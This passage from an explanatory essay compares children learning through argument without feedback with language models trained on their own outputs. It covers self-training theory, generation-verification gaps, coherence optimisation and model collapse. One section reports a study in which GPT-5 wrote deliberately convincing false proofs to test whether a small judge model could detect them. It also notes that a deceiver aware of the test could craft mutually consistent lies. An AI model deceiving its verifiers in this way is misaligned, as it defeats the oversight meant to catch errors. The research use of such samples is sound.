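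The children don't seem to have agreed just to be polite. Tudge contrasts his results with a 1982 experiment by Ames and Murray, in which children gave up right answers when an adult gave wrong ones but soon returned to the right ones. In Tudge's study, most of the change remained a month later. He acknowledges that his silence may have contributed, because children expect an adult to challenge a wrong answer and may have taken his silence for approval.

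### Which child gave way

Hearing a different opinion was not enough to change a child's rule. Tudge's coders used recordings of the sessions to judge which children had adopted their partner's reasoning and which had merely given in so they could move on. Weaker partners who adopted the other child's reasoning gained an average of 1.10 rules, while stronger partners who did so lost an average of 1.33. Children who didn't adopt their partner's reasoning barely changed.

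Ten of the 19 weaker partners adopted the other child's reasoning, as did 9 of the 17 stronger partners. Both rates are about 53 percent, so there is no sign that these children preferred the better reasoning. But the comparison is rough, because some children may never have heard their partner's reasoning.

For the weaker child, a partner is an outside source of better ideas. But the pair as a whole is more like a closed loop in which a model compares several of its own answers. One child already had the better rule, and the two had to work out whose rule was better without being able to check.

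Each child's confidence may have decided many of the arguments. In six of the mismatched pairs, the stronger child's rule gave definite answers and the weaker child's rule involved guessing. The weaker child improved in all six, and no stronger child got worse. Of the other mismatched pairs, 14 improved, 14 got worse and one stayed the same. Of the 12 pairs that matched Rule 4 against Rule 2, where both children had definite answers, 5 improved and 7 got worse.

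Tudge thinks this explains why earlier research was more optimistic. Most of it used *conservation* problems, which test whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes, as when someone pours water into a taller glass. Children who understand this are usually certain, while those who don't are often less sure. Those studies therefore couldn't show whether a child won the argument by being right or by being confident.

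Tudge inferred the children's confidence from their rules rather than measuring it directly, and six pairs is a very small sample. If he is right, the children used confidence as a substitute for correctness. That helps when the more confident child also has the better method, but otherwise it can lead a child to abandon a better method, much as some language models abandon right answers when they review their own work.

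The children who worked alone are the closest match to a closed loop, since they had no one to learn from. On average they finished where they had started. But five of the seven who began with Rule 3 fell back to Rule 2, and four of the eight who began with Rule 5 also declined, while none of the eight who began with Rule 4 did.

Tudge suggests that inconsistency is uncomfortable, and that children may find it easier to return to a simpler, consistent rule than to keep using an inconsistent one. A child using Rule 3 suspects that distance matters but doesn't know how. If she ignores that suspicion, her answers become consistent, but she gives up a true idea. This is a clear example of resolving a conflict in the wrong direction, although it comes from only a handful of children.

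Some of the decline might be a statistical artefact, because children who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next, even without a partner in between. Among children who began with Rule 5, the stronger partners declined no more often than children who worked alone. When Tudge removed everyone who had started with Rule 1 or Rule 5, the weaker partners still gained 0.65 of a rule. The stronger partners still lost 0.56, but with only nine of them left, the loss a month later was no longer statistically significant.

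So the evidence that argument helped the weaker children is firmer than the evidence that it harmed the stronger ones. But the artefact can't easily explain why the stronger partners who adopted the other child's reasoning fell by more than one rule, while those who didn't adopt it did not decline.

### When both children are wrong

The argument from conflict would be harder to defend if two children who were both wrong reached the right answer by arguing with each other. A weaker child learning from a stronger one doesn't undermine it, because the stronger child already had the better rule.

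Tudge lists Ames and Murray's "When two wrongs make a right" among the studies in which pairs of children who both lacked conservation benefited from working together. In a later review, Butera and colleagues describe it as a replication of work by the psychologists Willem Doise and Gabriel Mugny, who had found that children could make progress even with a less advanced partner. The reviewers conclude that the progress came from the conflict, since a less advanced partner has no superior skill to pass on.

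Tudge, however, cites several other experiments in which pairs who both lacked conservation did not improve, including some of Mugny and Doise's own. He also reports a possible explanation by Smith and Murray, who found that children improved if they had been certain of their wrong answer but not if they had been unsure. This is plausible because a child who is guessing has no firm belief for a disagreement to upset.

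Tudge's own experiment gives little support to the idea that two children who are both wrong can improve by disagreeing. Of his 19 pairs who shared a rule, 3 improved, 7 got worse and 9 stayed the same. Many of these pairs probably had little to argue about, but partners who shared Rule 1, 3 or 5 could disagree whenever they guessed differently. Of those eight pairs, only one improved and five got worse.

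In *Conservation through conflict*, a 1991 thesis at the University of British Columbia, McBride tested whether children could benefit just from hearing about such a disagreement. The 136 children, aged 5 to 8, did standard conservation tasks with lengths and liquids, and versions of the same tasks told as stories. In half of the stories, two characters, neither of whom understood conservation, disagreed. The other half contained no conflict.

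For length, the children found the conflict story significantly easier than the standard task, but the story without conflict was not significantly easier. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, the conflict story was also significantly easier than the story without conflict. For liquid, the versions did not differ significantly in difficulty. McBride takes the length results as support for the claim that a conflict between two wrong answers can be enough to stimulate a child's thinking.

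The length results have a simpler explanation. Suppose two sticks are equally long but one extends further. Two characters who both deny that the sticks are equal can disagree only if each picks a different stick as the longer one. A child who listens to them might say "the same" as a compromise, which would be right only because the correct answer on this problem happens to lie between theirs. If one stick were longer, compromising would lead her to the wrong answer.

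Compromise can't fully explain the improvement, because children could also compromise on the liquid task, where the conflict made no significant difference. Still, the experiment shows only that a child may answer one kind of question better after hearing a disagreement. We could conclude that the disagreement taught her a principle only if it also helped her on problems where compromise gives the wrong answer.

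### What feedback adds

Tudge, Winterhoff and Hogan (1996), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Collaborative Problem Solving with and without Feedback*, used the balance beam again with 180 children aged 6 to 9. This time, two thirds of the children got feedback from the materials, and they improved significantly more than the rest. Working with a partner helped only the children who got no feedback, probably because children who can see for themselves which prediction was right gain little from another child's opinion.

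With or without feedback, children were much more likely to benefit from a partner who reasoned at a higher level, provided the two reached a shared understanding. A partner can therefore partly replace feedback, but this depends on the partner reasoning better than the child.

The source of the conflict also matters. In *A comparison of four types of cognitive conflict*, Druyan (2001) gave balance problems to 395 preschoolers, third-graders and fifth-graders. Some children saw a physical conflict or felt it through their own bodies, and others met a conflict with another child or with an adult. Bodily conflict was best at getting preschoolers to consider distance. Conflict with an adult was best at helping schoolchildren combine distance with weight, while conflict with another child was significantly effective only in the fifth grade.

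A child who feels something that contradicts her expectation experiences a conflict, but she also gets information from the world. The preschool result therefore shows how useful conflict can be when it comes with an outside signal. The fifth-grade result is better evidence for conflict between children, although one child in a pair may have understood the problem better than the other.

### Feedback when the child already has a method

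Feedback does not always help, however. In *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) gave second- and third-graders problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The right answer is 9, but many children think the equals sign means "work out the total" and write 12 or 15. All 108 children in the first experiment had failed every such problem on an earlier test.

The experimenters taught half of the children, chosen at random, to add up the complete side and then find the number that makes the other side equal to it. The other children practised comparing sums, which didn't help with these problems. All the children then worked through 12 problems. After each one, some were told whether their answer was right, and the others got no feedback.

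Among the children who hadn't learned the method, those without feedback averaged 18 percent on the final test and those with feedback averaged 50 percent. Hearing "wrong" gave the children with feedback a reason to try something else, even though they weren't told the correct answer or how to find it. Of the 22 children without feedback, 9 used the same wrong method on all nine problems with sums on both sides. Their method gave an answer every time, so they had no conflict to notice.

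The children who had learned the method did worse with feedback, averaging 62 percent on the final test compared with 81 percent for those who got no feedback. A second experiment included 95 children, all of whom had learned the method. Those without feedback averaged 83 percent, those who heard the correct answer after each problem averaged 78 percent, and those who heard all the answers at the end averaged 71 percent. These differences were smaller than in the first experiment, but both kinds of feedback significantly reduced the chance of a perfect score.

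One explanation is that a child who knows a correct method already has a standard for checking her answers. She can add up both sides and see whether they match, so feedback mostly repeats what she could find out alone. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest that processing this redundant feedback may use up attention, or that hearing about mistakes may make a child less confident in the method. Their measures of difficulty and self-assessment supported neither suggestion. In both experiments, children who got feedback after each answer tried more kinds of incorrect methods.

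This partly supports a yes to the weak form of the question, since a learner who already holds a standard can sometimes keep to it better without an outside signal. But an adult had given these children their standard a few minutes earlier. In the first experiment, the children without feedback used a correct method on 90 percent of the main practice problems and then scored 81 percent on the test, so they kept most of what they had learned but didn't go beyond it.

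The harm from feedback may also be specific to people or to this task. If the harm depends on attention or self-confidence, it gives little reason to expect answer keys to harm a language model. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson measured the effect right after practice and only on this type of arithmetic.

### What children bring to the experiment

The studies also use small samples and a narrow range of tasks. Tudge's most informative comparisons involve groups of 6 to 19 children or pairs, and he says his results need replication. Problems about lengths, liquids, balance beams and sums all have definite right answers, so none of this research shows what happens when children argue about fairness or whether a story is good.

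Even the youngest children in Tudge's study had spent five years lifting, dropping and balancing things before they saw his beam. If a child starts to consider distance after arguing with her partner, she may have worked out from the argument that distance matters, or the argument may have reminded her of how a seesaw behaves. In the second case, she already had the standard from experience but had not applied it. Improvement without feedback therefore can't show that a child reached a standard she had never encountered, and researchers can't settle the question by testing children who have no experience of weight, because no such children exist.

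The children also had only one session to argue. A training loop can run for many rounds, each starting from the results of the last, and one session can't show whether a small tendency to choose the wrong side would fade or grow over ten more rounds.

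## Theory of when a closed loop improves

A training loop can run for a hundred rounds, and mathematics can help predict where it will end up. Several theorems show that a model can become more accurate by training on its own labels. Each one assumes some connection between the model's own signal and the truth, and that assumption brings in the external standard.

### The ceiling on majority voting

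Suppose a model faces many questions, each with three possible answers. On 60 percent of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. On the other 40 percent, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, the right answer has 0.3 and the other wrong answer has 0.2. The model's accuracy is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

On every question, a vote over enough samples picks the answer to which the model assigns probability 0.5. If training copied the votes perfectly, accuracy would rise from 0.42 to 0.60 in one round without any outside signal. But the model would stop giving the right answer on the 40 percent of questions where the vote is wrong.

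Gentler updates eventually lead to the same result. In the table below, each round squares the probability of every answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is right.

| Round | Right answer, 60% group | Right answer, 40% group | Accuracy | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
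| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

More rounds can't raise accuracy above 0.60, the share of questions on which the right answer is the most probable one before training begins. Squaring makes large probabilities larger relative to small ones but never changes their order, so the most probable answer at the start stays the most probable after any number of rounds. A vote over only a few samples will sometimes pick another answer by chance, but this doesn't help here. Such a switch is equally likely whether the most probable answer is right or wrong, and that answer is right on more than half the questions, so on average the model loses more right answers than it gains.

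This reasoning treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the earlier model, which often failed to carry when working out 17 × 24, usually carries when working out 13 × 25. Training on the second question might make it carry more often on the first, and 408 could then become more common than 308 there without having won a vote. But training on 308 could also make the model carry less often on the second question. A theorem showing that a loop can pass the ceiling therefore has to give conditions under which training on right answers affects other questions more than training on wrong answers does.

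### When right labels outvote wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known conditions of this kind. It covers classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. One classifier, the teacher, puts pseudo-labels on unlabelled pictures, and a second, the student, learns from them. In practice the student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, even though nobody corrected the labels.

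In their analysis, the student has to fit the pseudo-labels and also give a picture the same label after a small alteration, such as a crop or a slight blur. Two pictures are neighbours if small alterations could make them overlap. The proof needs two assumptions about the pictures:

- *Expansion* means that every sufficiently small set of pictures from one class has a neighbourhood in that class at least c times as large as the set itself.
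- *Separation* means that small alterations almost never change what a picture truly shows. The exceptions make up a fraction μ of all pictures.

For example, suppose the teacher labels 100 pictures of cats as dogs and labels all the other cats correctly. If c is 6, those 100 pictures and their neighbours include at least 600 cats, so at least 500 of them have the right label. A student that repeats the 100 mistakes must either treat neighbouring pictures differently or also call the 500 neighbours dogs, which contradicts 500 pseudo-labels. Calling them all cats contradicts only 100, so the best-fitting student corrects the teacher's mistakes.

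The theorem gives this bound:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

The guarantee requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. With a teacher error of 12 percent in every class, c = 6 and μ = 0.5 percent, the student's error is at most 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 percent. If the assumptions still hold when the student becomes the next teacher, more rounds bring the guaranteed maximum down towards 2 percent, but no lower, because some pictures have misleading neighbours.

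The teacher brings in most of the standard, because it learned from labelled examples. Wei and colleagues also prove a result without a teacher, in which the student only has to classify neighbouring examples alike and use every class often enough. It can then recover the true classes with an error of at most 2μ or cμ/(c − 1), whichever is larger, but only up to a renaming of the classes. For example, it can separate cats from dogs but can't determine which group to call cats.

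This second result comes closer to the strong form of the question, since the student learns a boundary that nobody showed it. But the photographs come from outside the loop, and the theorem applies because real cats resemble each other. People also choose the alterations, and so decide which differences matter. Changing a picture's colours is fine if the task is to tell cats from dogs, for example, but not if it is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because colour shows ripeness.

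Expansion can also fail. If a teacher mistakes every white cat in snow for a fox, and no small alteration connects these pictures to other cats, they have no correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the error. Wei and colleagues looked for neighbours among images from a picture-generating network and found correctly classified ones close to typical mistakes. That makes the expansion assumption plausible for photographs, but the theorem doesn't cover long written answers. Even if it did, it wouldn't apply to the voting example, because the leading answer there is wrong on 40 percent of questions, more than a third.

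### Judging answers better than producing them

A loop can also pass the voting ceiling if the model judges answers by something other than how often it gives them. Take a question from the 40 percent group, where the right answer has probability 0.3, and have the model check each answer before training on it. If the model accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

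(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The right answer has moved from second place to first, which no vote could have achieved.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this improvement into a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

where J is the average quality of the answers by the true standard. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. The gap in this example is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. For any single question, some algebra shows that the gap equals the covariance between an answer's correctness and the weight the verifier gives it, divided by the average weight. It is positive exactly when right answers get more weight on average than wrong ones.

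One round of training then improves the model by at least gap − ε, where ε measures how far the updated model falls short of the filtered answers. J depends on the external standard, and nothing in the loop calculates it. A closed loop therefore can't measure its own gap, and researchers need an answer key to find out whether the gap is positive.

A positive gap in one round doesn't guarantee improvement in the next. Suppose the misconception behind the leading wrong answer also affects the checking, so that the model accepts this answer 90 percent of the time, the right one 80 percent and the third one 20 percent. The first round removes most instances of the third answer, and accuracy on the question rises from 0.30 to 0.33. After that, nearly all the remaining answers are either the right one or the leading wrong one, and the verifier accepts the wrong one more often. If the verifier doesn't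 change, accuracy falls to 0.16 by the tenth round and eventually approaches zero.

In general, repeated filtering by an unchanged verifier converges on the answer the verifier rates highest, as long as the model sometimes produces that answer. Accuracy is then limited to the share of questions on which the highest-rated answer is correct. Majority voting is the special case in which the most common answer is rated highest.

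Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models from 2024 and earlier, sampling 128 answers per question. On school mathematics, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap, while medium and large models had one if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew with pretraining computation. It also grew when a stronger model judged the answers, and shrank when a stronger model wrote them, probably because its mistakes are harder to spot.

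The gap almost vanished on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers changed that score by less than a third of a percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that has never learned a composer's birthplace has little to check a guess against.

A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, but the smaller models had gaps of about zero even on four-by-four puzzles, while filtering took the largest Qwen-2 model from about 9 to 26 percent.

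When Song and colleagues trained models over several rounds, the gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for 7-billion-parameter models as for 72-billion-parameter ones. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as in the voting table. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their measured gap in the first round because they had learned to write answers in the required format, so some of the apparent progress did not come from better judgement.

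### Sharpening towards the likeliest answer

A model can also score an answer without writing a verdict, by using the probability it assigns to that answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies loops that use this score. It describes self-improvement as sharpening, which shifts a model towards the answers it already scores most highly.

A model needs training to give its most likely answer because it writes one piece of text at a time, and choosing the likeliest piece at each step can miss the likeliest complete answer. Suppose each answer has two words. The first word is A with probability 0.6, and three different second words are then equally likely, so each answer that starts with A has probability 0.2. The first word is B with probability 0.4, and the second word is then always the same, so the one answer that starts with B has probability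 0.4. Choosing the likeliest word at each step gives an answer that starts with A, although the answer that starts with B is twice as likely.

When answers are long, finding the most likely one can be computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. This generation-verification gap is purely computational. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing existing information cannot create new information. A sharpening loop is consistent with this theorem because it only makes information already in the model easier to extract.

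The cost depends on how often the model already produces its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, C, as the average over all questions of

1 / (probability of the likeliest answer)

In the voting example, C is 2. If a model gives its likeliest answer only once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000. Suppose the loop samples many answers, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes on it. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed level of sharpness, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

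C × log|Π| / ε²

Here |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and ε is the share of questions on which the loop may fail. The proof assumes that one of these models can reproduce the selected answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per question can do much better. Drawing more samples for harder questions replaces ε² with ε in the formula, and a form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid the dependence on C.

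Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. With the log of the answer's probability as the reward, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to its

(original probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Setting β to 1 squares the probabilities, as in the voting table. Weaker penalties sharpen the model faster.

In these theorems, a loop succeeds if it makes the model give its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A loop that makes the model wrong every time on the 40 percent group has therefore sharpened it perfectly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the most likely answer is a useful one. The loop still relies on a latent standard, because pretraining must already have made right answers more likely than wrong ones.

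They tested that assumption with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, Phi3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. So the assumption often holds on average, but it could still fail on a particular question or topic.

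### How noisy a verifier can be

A verifier can be right on average and still vary too much for a model to learn from. In the single-author preprint *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) divides self-improvement into a generator, a verifier and an updater, and asks when one pass through all three should increase a model's capability.

He first shows that a wide class of updates can be written as the average, over the model's answers y to questions x, of

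V(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the change to the weights that makes answer y more likely, and the score V sets how strongly that change is applied. If V is the same for every answer, the changes cancel out on average and the model has no tendency to improve. So a loop needs a verifier that scores some answers differently from others, even if that verifier isn't a separate component.

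Chojecki's main result, the Variance Inequality, is a condition under which the expected change in capability is positive. It involves five quantities: how well the internal score agrees with an external one, the noise in generation, the noise in verification, the size of each update, and the curvature of capability as the weights change. A small update in roughly the right direction usually increases capability. But the benefit of an update grows in proportion to its size, while the damage from noise grows with the square of its size, so a loop with an unreliable signal has to make small updates.

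He also identifies a "Hallucination Barrier" for systems in which the same model generates and verifies. The model's verdicts are then about as noisy as its answers, and he argues that self-correction typically fails to produce lasting gains. He advises strengthening the verifier before the generator, for example by running code, checking proofs or combining several judges. Measurements by Song and colleagues offer some support. None of their three kinds of check raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model by more than about 2.5 points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.65 points.

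The Variance Inequality is a sufficient condition, so a loop that violates it might still improve. The positive gaps in medium and large models also show that a model can gain from judging its own work for at least a round or two, so "barrier" is too strong a word. The external score provides the standard, since it comes from tests outside the model. If the internal score doesn't agree with the external one, a less noisy verifier only moves the model more steadily in the wrong direction. Chojecki expects this agreement to weaken as a model optimises its internal score.

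### Coherence across many questions

A voting loop assesses each question separately, but people often catch mistakes by noticing that an answer doesn't fit with other things they believe. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of loops that do something similar. It presents the theory partly as a way to make reflective equilibrium precise.

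The theory scores a complete set of answers, one for each question. Put the questions in any order, and let the model predict each answer after seeing the earlier questions with their answers. The coherence of the set is

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

This is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set. It's never positive, and values closer to zero mean the answers are easier to predict from one another. The definition requires the order of the questions not to matter, which is only approximately true of language models.

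In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 0.7 equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, each pairing mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the fries. For each food separately, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3, less than the 0.35 for mustard on burgers or ketchup on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

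Here the answer to one question changes which answer gets the most votes on another, so coherence can get past the limit of voting on each question separately. But the example doesn't show that this improves the answers, since nothing makes mayonnaise the correct sauce.

With many questions, nobody can compare every possible set of answers, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The loop starts with provisional answers, picks a question at random, and has the model answer it again while seeing its current answers to the others. Over many repetitions, the loop spends most of its time on highly coherent sets, although Qiu and colleagues don't prove that it gets there quickly. Debate, in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other, is the case with only two questions. Internal coherence maximisation, which researchers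 have tried on judgements of truth and quality, optimises a close variant of χ.

### Why a compact set of answers might be accurate

Coherence has an exact link to data compression. An efficient code gives likely messages shorter descriptions than unlikely ones. For example, a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Describing a set of answers therefore takes −χ bits, rounded up. The most coherent answers have the shortest description, and a short description usually means that a few patterns account for many answers.

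Statisticians have long favoured short descriptions because they limit overfitting, in which a learner matches its examples without finding the pattern behind them. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for coherence. Take N randomly chosen questions with known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between a set's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all of them is at most

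√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For a set that takes 100 bits to describe, with δ = 0.05, the bound is 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and 10 points with 10,000. The external standard enters through N, the number of known answers, so without labels there is no bound and coherence alone guarantees nothing.

The main theorem concerns the choice of prior, which is the model that supplies the probabilities in χ. The loop now picks the set of answers with the best accuracy on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty for length. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, its accuracy is at least

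A − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] + √[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] × (H − KL)

A is the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from a reference distribution, which can be the one that generated the data. H measures how varied those sets are, and KL measures how badly the prior approximates the reference distribution. Only KL depends on the prior, so the guarantee is strongest when the prior is closest to the distribution that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available, because it has learned from the largest sample.

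The theorem holds only for extremely small values of δ, where log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, log₂(1/δ) might have to be around 1,000. With 2,000 labelled questions, the first penalty would then be 100 percentage points, which leaves almost no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising a lower bound means little unless the bound is tight, because anyone can subtract something from a valid bound and then find the method that maximises what remains. They haven't compared coherence with rival methods, and they present the theorem as a reason to use a pretrained prior, not as proof that coherence works best.

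### What the pretrained prior supplies

In practice, these loops often maximise coherence alone, with no labelled questions during the loop. Qiu and colleagues explain this with an identity that follows from the rules of probability:

log P(new | old) + log P(old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new)

"Old" stands for the examples the model learned from, and "new" for its answers to new questions. Since the old examples are fixed, making the new answers predictable from them is the same as finding new answers that are compact and also make the old examples easy to predict. A loop that seems to have no labels therefore still favors answers that agree with its training data.

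They conjecture that, with the right number of new questions, maximising coherence becomes equivalent to the labelled procedure in the main theorem. They offer a heuristic argument for this, not a proof. If the conjecture is right, too many new questions would overwhelm what the model learned from the old ones, a particular danger in a niche subject with little training data.

Qiu and colleagues state that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, so their theory answers the weak form of the question. Their definition of accuracy also limits what the theory can guarantee, because it counts an answer as accurate if it matches one drawn from the distribution that generates the data. This may be close to the truth when experts generate the data, but if the data come from people who share a misconception, a prior that matches the data perfectly will contain the misconception too, and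 correcting it would count as a loss of accuracy.

They consider the objection that coherence would favour any consistent falsehood, such as a well-made conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has seen so many facts that most falsehoods will conflict with something it has learned. That doesn't help with a misconception that runs through the training data. They also leave open whether the available signals are enough to single out one best equilibrium.

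One of their examples of progress through coherence is special relativity, which they trace to a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the behaviour of fast-moving objects. But physicists had measurements to help them decide which ideas to give up, and a closed loop has none.

### Preliminary experiments with coherence

In the first of three small experiments by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and deliberately wrong ones that it tried to make convincing. The judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was too small a model to follow the mathematics, and when it scored solutions separately, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. The researchers then measured how much more likely a group of about five related solutions became when the judge saw them together, and this measure favoured the honest solutions.

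This result is striking for such a weak judge, and a plausible explanation is that false solutions fit badly with other mathematics. But the deception was produced on request, and a deceiver who knew about the test could try to write a set of lies that supported each other. Qiu and colleagues suggest that optimising for plausibility across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That claim goes well beyond both this experiment and their theorems.

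The second experiment compared types of prior by testing whether, among eight models, those with more coherent answers also had better ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. As the priors got larger, the match improved most when the prior was a model with only pretraining and least when it was tuned for chat. This fits the theory's advice to stay close to the source of the data, although the sample is small and LMArena ratings measure popularity rather than truth.

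The third experiment is the most direct test of improvement. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems and then revised its answers by Gibbs sampling for 40 rounds. Its weights never changed, so any improvement came from having its other answers in the prompt. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy also rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent on 200 separate problems, so the benefit wasn't limited to problems whose answers the model had revised.

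Meta reports that the same model scored 44.4 percent on these problems with different prompts. The loop may therefore have brought out an ability the model already had, as the sharpening account predicts. Some runs also collapsed into a narrow range of responses when the model drew new answers only from its latest context, so the researchers drew half of the answers from the original context instead.

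The average run reached 45.9 percent accuracy in its best round, usually around the twentieth, and had lost about ten points by the end. Picking each run's best round exaggerates the peak, since some rounds do well by luck. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early when accuracy starts to fall, but measuring accuracy requires an answer key.

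## Theory of when a closed loop drifts, collapses or settles on the wrong standard

A loop that improves for a few rounds can still end up worse than it began. It may lose variety in its outputs, drift from its starting point, or settle on consistently wrong answers. These failures can occur together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Loss of variety

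The simplest case has no filter or score, only a model trained to imitate its own output. Let the model be a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose mean gives its centre and whose variance measures its spread. In each round it produces n random numbers. The next model is the normal distribution that makes those numbers most probable, called the maximum-likelihood fit.

The variance of the new curve is the average squared distance between the numbers and their own average. This tends to come out too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. The expected result is

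new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the loop loses 1 percent of its variance per round on average. That leaves about 37 percent of the original variance after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. A typical run keeps about 13 percent after 100 rounds, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel when multiplied. If the variance falls by half and then rises by half, it ends at 75 percent of where it began.

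A model that chooses among separate answers can collapse in a similar way. If it gives some answer 1 percent of the time, there is about a 37 percent chance that 100 samples won't include that answer. A successor that copies those samples will then never give it, and no later round can bring it back. Eventually only one answer remains, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines as total collapse. The chance that a particular answer is the one that remains equals its probability at the start. A model that initially gives the correct answer, 408, three times in eight would therefore have a three-in-eight chance of ending up always right, and would otherwise end up always wrong.

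Pure imitation therefore doesn't favour wrong answers, unlike the vote that always picked 308. Its average accuracy stays the same, but a rare right answer becomes much harder to find by repeated sampling. If the right answer starts at 1 percent, the chance that 100 samples include it falls from 63 percent at the start to 1 percent by the end. Reinforcement learning on a model's own rewards can also narrow its answers, but in that case the rewards cause the narrowing.

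### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. They attribute the decline to finite samples, models too limited to represent the data, and training procedures that don't find the best fit.

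To test this on language, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then continued every passage in the collection, and the next model trained on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next words.

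Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, they lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

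Finite sampling probably wasn't the only cause of the decline. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so every round favoured common phrases. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption in earlier work that each round's data replaces the old data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the first. When the new stories replaced the old ones, later models became worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models predicted the original kind as well as the first model did, or better, though they also trained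 for more steps.

A simple statistical model explains the difference. Suppose each round fits a straight-line relationship with d inputs to T noisy examples, and the fitted line generates the next round's examples. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the first model's expected error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, this is 0.1. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds and reaches 10 after 100 rounds. If the data accumulate, the error is

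0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

after n rounds. It is about 0.16 after 100 rounds and can never exceed 0.165. The data from round i make up only a fraction 1/i of the total at that point, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. Remarkably, this works even though the original data have shrunk to 1 percent of the total by round 100.

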